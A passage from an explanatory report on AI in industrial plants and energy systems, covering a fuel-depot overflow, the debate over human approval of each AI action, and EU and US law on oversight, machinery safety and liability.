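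A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. About 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6 am. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The walls around the tanks then leaked, so fuel and firefighting water got into the ground.

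The depot nominally had a gauge, alarms, operators and an independent switch. The gauge, alarms and operators depended on one instrument, which had stuck repeatedly in the months before. With the illustrative values above, one demand in 1,000 would lead to an accident (0.1 × 0.01), but for this demand both probabilities of failure were effectively 1.

The switch had its own sensor, so its failure has a different explanation. A protection that acts only in emergencies can be broken for years without anyone knowing. If hidden faults occur λ times a year and a test every T years finds and repairs them, the average chance that the protection is out of action is roughly

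λ × T / 2

With λ = 0.02, this gives the 0.01 used above for a test every year and 0.05 for a test every five years. If the test itself leaves the switch disabled, the chance is 1 until somebody notices.

As at Milford Haven, flow readings could have exposed the fault. Software that compared them with the tank's level could have done so within minutes. Making this comparison is a good use for AI at a depot, provided the AI's warning can stop the flow and the switch at the top of the tank works independently of the AI.

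### The dispute over approving each action

Manufacturing Today describes a factory where an AI system works through the night and staff arrive to a long queue of recommendations that haven't taken effect. It criticizes the term "human in the loop" for not specifying which decisions need approval, how quickly a person must respond, what evidence they should receive or who is accountable afterwards. It says companies should sort decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty, and let the routine ones proceed within limits.

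By contrast, Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) states that removing control from operators adds unnecessary risk and that AI is most valuable when it supports their decisions. Its example is an assistant that uses manuals and system history to answer questions, without changing any control logic. Emerson accepts full autonomy as a longer-term goal, so the disagreement is partly about timing.

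Both arguments involve commercial interests. Emerson sells the assistant, and Manufacturing Today quotes executives from UiPath, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which sell automation or AI agents. Neither article measures how approval affects accidents. Applying both positions to particular actions is more informative.

| Action | Speed | Reversibility | Worst likely consequence | Approve each time? |
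|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to data-centre cooling | Every five minutes | High | Wasted power, warm servers | No |
| Small valve movement on a proven column | Continuous | High within narrow limits | Product below standard | No |
| Restart of a machine after a repair | Minutes to hours | None if somebody is inside | Death | Yes |
| Higher limit for reactor temperature | Days | Low once equipment is damaged | Explosion | Yes, through management of change |
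| Shutdown of an overheating reactor | Seconds | High, but costly | Explosion if late | No, an interlock should act |

The critics are right about the first two rows of the table. An operator who approved 288 cooling changes a day would soon stop reading them, and the next round could correct a bad one. Yokogawa reports that the Yokkaichi distillation column ran for most of a year without problems, which is some evidence against Emerson's general claim about risk, but this is only one column and the company's own account.

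Emerson's position is much stronger for restarts and changes to limits. These are rare enough for a person to examine properly, and a few minutes' delay matters far less than a death. Neither approval nor a slow AI model is suitable for the overheating reactor, as the time budget for operators showed.

Whether an action needs approval can depend on the plant's current state, so the approval rule has to take that state into account. Manufacturing Today gives the example of stopping a machine, which may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous in the middle of a time-sensitive process. If the software can't reliably determine the plant's state, the action should wait for a person to approve it.

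The hardest actions to handle are urgent, irreversible and too complicated for a fixed rule. Approval would come too late, and a wrong automatic action could do permanent damage. A site would do better to change the process so that it doesn't have to choose between these risks, for instance by installing a larger buffer tank that gives operators another 20 minutes to decide.

Closed-loop operation can also leave it unclear who may stop the AI. According to Yokogawa, operators at Yokkaichi phoned a colleague several times during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. The AI's actions turned out to be fine, but an operator who phones before stopping the AI may lose the minutes in which stopping it would help. The plant could have given every operator written permission to stop the AI first and explain afterwards,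 even if that meant a few unnecessary interruptions.

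## What laws and regulators require

When the operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, they were asking about their plant's rules. The law sets a minimum for such rules but seldom requires a person to approve what an AI system does. People often confuse a requirement for human approval with two other requirements.

| Duty | Who mainly carries it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
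| Make human oversight possible | The supplier | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
| Have a person approve or check an action before it happens | The company that runs the equipment | US rules on reactor controls and on restarting machines after lockout |
| Keep the workplace safe, whatever tools people use | The employer | The US Occupational Safety and Health Act; the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work |

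A company can meet one of these duties and breach another. A site where an operator must approve every setpoint still lacks proper oversight if the operator has no way to tell when the AI is unreliable. An employer who sends someone to work beside a known gas leak breaks the law even if the AI has an effective stop button. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, so it imposes none of the three duties.

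### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Suppliers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
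- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item takes more than a button, because a safe state would normally mean that a simpler controller takes over.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for power grids. A closed-loop system can therefore comply with Article 14 if people can understand, monitor and stop it.

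Article 14 requires the supplier to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they catch. A lenient regulator might accept an on-screen warning even if operators missed most wrong recommendations, as participants did in one of the experiments described earlier. A stricter regulator could reply that such operators aren't overseeing the system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this gap between the legal wording and what an inspector can measure. One way to provide evidence would be to plant test errors and see whether operators catch them.

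Article 26 requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs a supervisor's permission to refuse a recommendation arguably lacks that authority.

### Which energy uses count as high-risk

The Act lists AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that under the draft, a system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is a "critical entity", an organization that a government has designated as essential. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at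 a smaller one that lacks this designation.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples:

| AI use | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Finding anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Predicting outages and warning the control room, which decides what to do | No |
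| Forecasting electricity demand, with safety handled separately | No |
| Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart, because supporting an operator's decision and giving an operator something to check can be the same thing. The supplier of a tool that does both can't be confident of the tool's classification.

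The draft also tends to leave out tools whose output goes to a person who decides. The Commission reasons, correctly, that a false outage warning doesn't itself cause an outage, but an operator may switch loads because of a false warning, or relax because no warning came. The Commission assumes that operators will reliably catch a tool's errors, yet it exempts the tool from the rules meant to help them do so. This approach is easier to defend when a planner has a week to decide than when an operator has four minutes.

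The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

That version will have to reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new definition, a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of activities such as performance optimization, automation or quality control doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

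An AI system that saves energy by adjusting grid voltages in closed-loop mode may be exempt because its purpose is optimization, but a bad setting could damage equipment or cut power to a hospital. The supplier might argue that separate protection would act first, but the amendment doesn't specify whether an independent safeguard means that a failure no longer "endangers" anyone.

### Mining, construction and other plants

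Mines, building sites, refineries and chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. Article 14 may therefore not apply to an AI system that recommends a setpoint for a chemical reactor, plans routes in a mine or does the calculations for a concrete beam, although an error could kill someone. For the beam, the main legal safeguard is still the engineer's responsibility for a signed design.

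Such a system can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law regulates and that requires third-party assessment. These products include pressure equipment, which is common in refineries, and equipment for explosive atmospheres, which is common in both refineries and coal mines. An AI system that decides when to relieve pressure in a vessel might qualify, while one that only recommends a more profitable temperature probably wouldn't.

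Companies that supply or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, even if the system isn't high-risk. Until the July amendment, they had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of knowledge.

### Dates after the July 2026 amendment

The EU postponed most of the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
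|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. A supplier that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A grid company could therefore install a new copy of an old system in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Suppliers of learned models will have to judge whether retraining on new data significantly changes the design, and a supplier that wants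 to avoid the duties has a reason to put off useful updates.

The amendment treats machinery differently. It moves the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex to which most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, including those on human oversight. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of factory robots and driverless trucks will therefore get their oversight duties from machinery law.

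### The Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, listed on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027. Some older articles give the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a table from the compliance company IBF Solutions shows.

The regulation requires a third party to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that contain such systems. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, lists camera systems that detect people and autonomous anti-collision devices as examples of AI devices that affect a machine's safety. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and people must be able to correct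 the machine at all times.

The term "self-evolving" is hard to interpret. Most learned models stop changing once the supplier installs them, so a person detector trained in a laboratory and then frozen might not seem to qualify. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial blog, argues for a wider reading that includes behaviour a system learned before installation. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector that decides whether a robot may restart could avoid the compulsory assessment, even though it can miss a kneeling worker as easily as a detector that keeps learning.

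Manufacturers' associations complained about this uncertainty and asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that third-party assessment is crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. The associations dropped the AI part of their request in March 2026 without giving a reason. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

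The new regulation sets separate rules for autonomous mobile machines. The old directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement and set no requirements for machines without one, according to a marked-up draft published by Taylor Wessing (2022). The farm machinery association CEMA says the new regulation requires the machine to send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. The supervisor may restart it remotely only when they can see the area where it moves and works, directly or through cameras.

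This only partly addresses the mining incidents described earlier, because those trucks restarted by themselves. The regulation still allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this doesn't create a hazard. The manufacturer has to judge in advance whether it would, for sites it may never have seen. State codes for autonomous mining, such as Western Australia's, deal more closely with the site.

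### Workplace law in the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 14. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has no standard specific to AI, so this general duty and the older standards for machines and chemicals apply to AI as to any other tool.

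To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or reduced it. An employer running a chemical plant would probably struggle to argue that its industry doesn't yet recognize wrong AI recommendations as a hazard. The hazard is an overheating reactor, which the industry has known about for generations, and the AI is only a new way of causing it.

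OSHA's older lockout standard requires someone to inspect the work area and confirm that people are clear before a machine is re-energized. Its process safety standard, also older, requires plants with threshold quantities of certain dangerous chemicals to follow management-of-change procedures, even if an AI system recommends the change and an operator agrees. Mines come under a separate safety law and agency.

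Nuclear power has the closest thing to an approval rule. Under federal regulations, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. An AI's recommendation to change power therefore can't replace that operator's consent. But these rules are a poor guide to what an AI controller might be allowed to do, because reactors also have automatic shutdown systems and regulators wrote the rules with human operators in mind. In May 2025, the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations extensively.

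Grid operators must follow reliability standards that became mandatory after the 2003 blackout. One standard requires certified staff in the control-room posts that manage the grid in real time. It doesn't require them to approve each action, which would be impractical because automatic controls adjust power plants every few seconds.

### When an operator approves a harmful recommendation

Suppose the AI assistant on the refinery drum from the earlier example relies on a level gauge stuck at a high reading and recommends cutting the feed. The operator approves this after 20 seconds without checking the second gauge. But the drum is nearly empty, so gas enters the liquid line, escapes through a pump and burns a technician.

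**The operator** may face discipline from the employer, but OSHA can't fine individual workers. EU law requires workers to take care of themselves and others as far as possible, in line with their training and instructions. In serious cases, national criminal law could also apply. A prosecutor would presumably ask whether the operator had time to check the second gauge and had been taught to do so.

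The employer has the hardest position to defend. Under the EU's framework directive, workers' duties don't affect the principle of the employer's responsibility. A US employer can argue that the accident resulted from misconduct it couldn't prevent, but it must show that it had a suitable rule, taught it, looked for violations and enforced it. If a site requires workers to check a second gauge before approving an AI output, but its log contains 200 approvals in a row that no manager ever asked about, the employer did little to enforce the rule.

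Workers' compensation usually prevents an injured US employee from suing the employer, so the technician's lawyers would probably turn to the supplier.

**The supplier** could be liable if the assistant was defective. The EU's new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. The technician would have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence. The operator's click wouldn't reduce the technician's claim, because under the directive a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the supplier's liability to the victim. The refinery couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its pump, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may well limit the amount.

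The dispute would then be about whether the assistant was defective. The supplier could say that it sold an advisory tool, told users to verify every recommendation and never promised to detect a stuck gauge. The technician could reply that stuck gauges are common and that a supplier should expect busy operators to accept plausible advice. The AI Act's mention of automation bias helps the technician's argument, even if the assistant isn't high-risk, because it makes it hard for the supplier to claim that overreliance was unforeseeable.

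No court appears to have published a ruling on a case like this, and the outcome could differ by country. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, so those claims remain under national law. In the United States, state courts differ on whether software is a product and on when a person's decision breaks the link between a defect and an injury. A supplier has a better chance of arguing that a person's decision broke that link if its system only recommends moving a valve than if the system moves the valve itself. Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to keep requiring a person's click, even where that person has no time to check anything.
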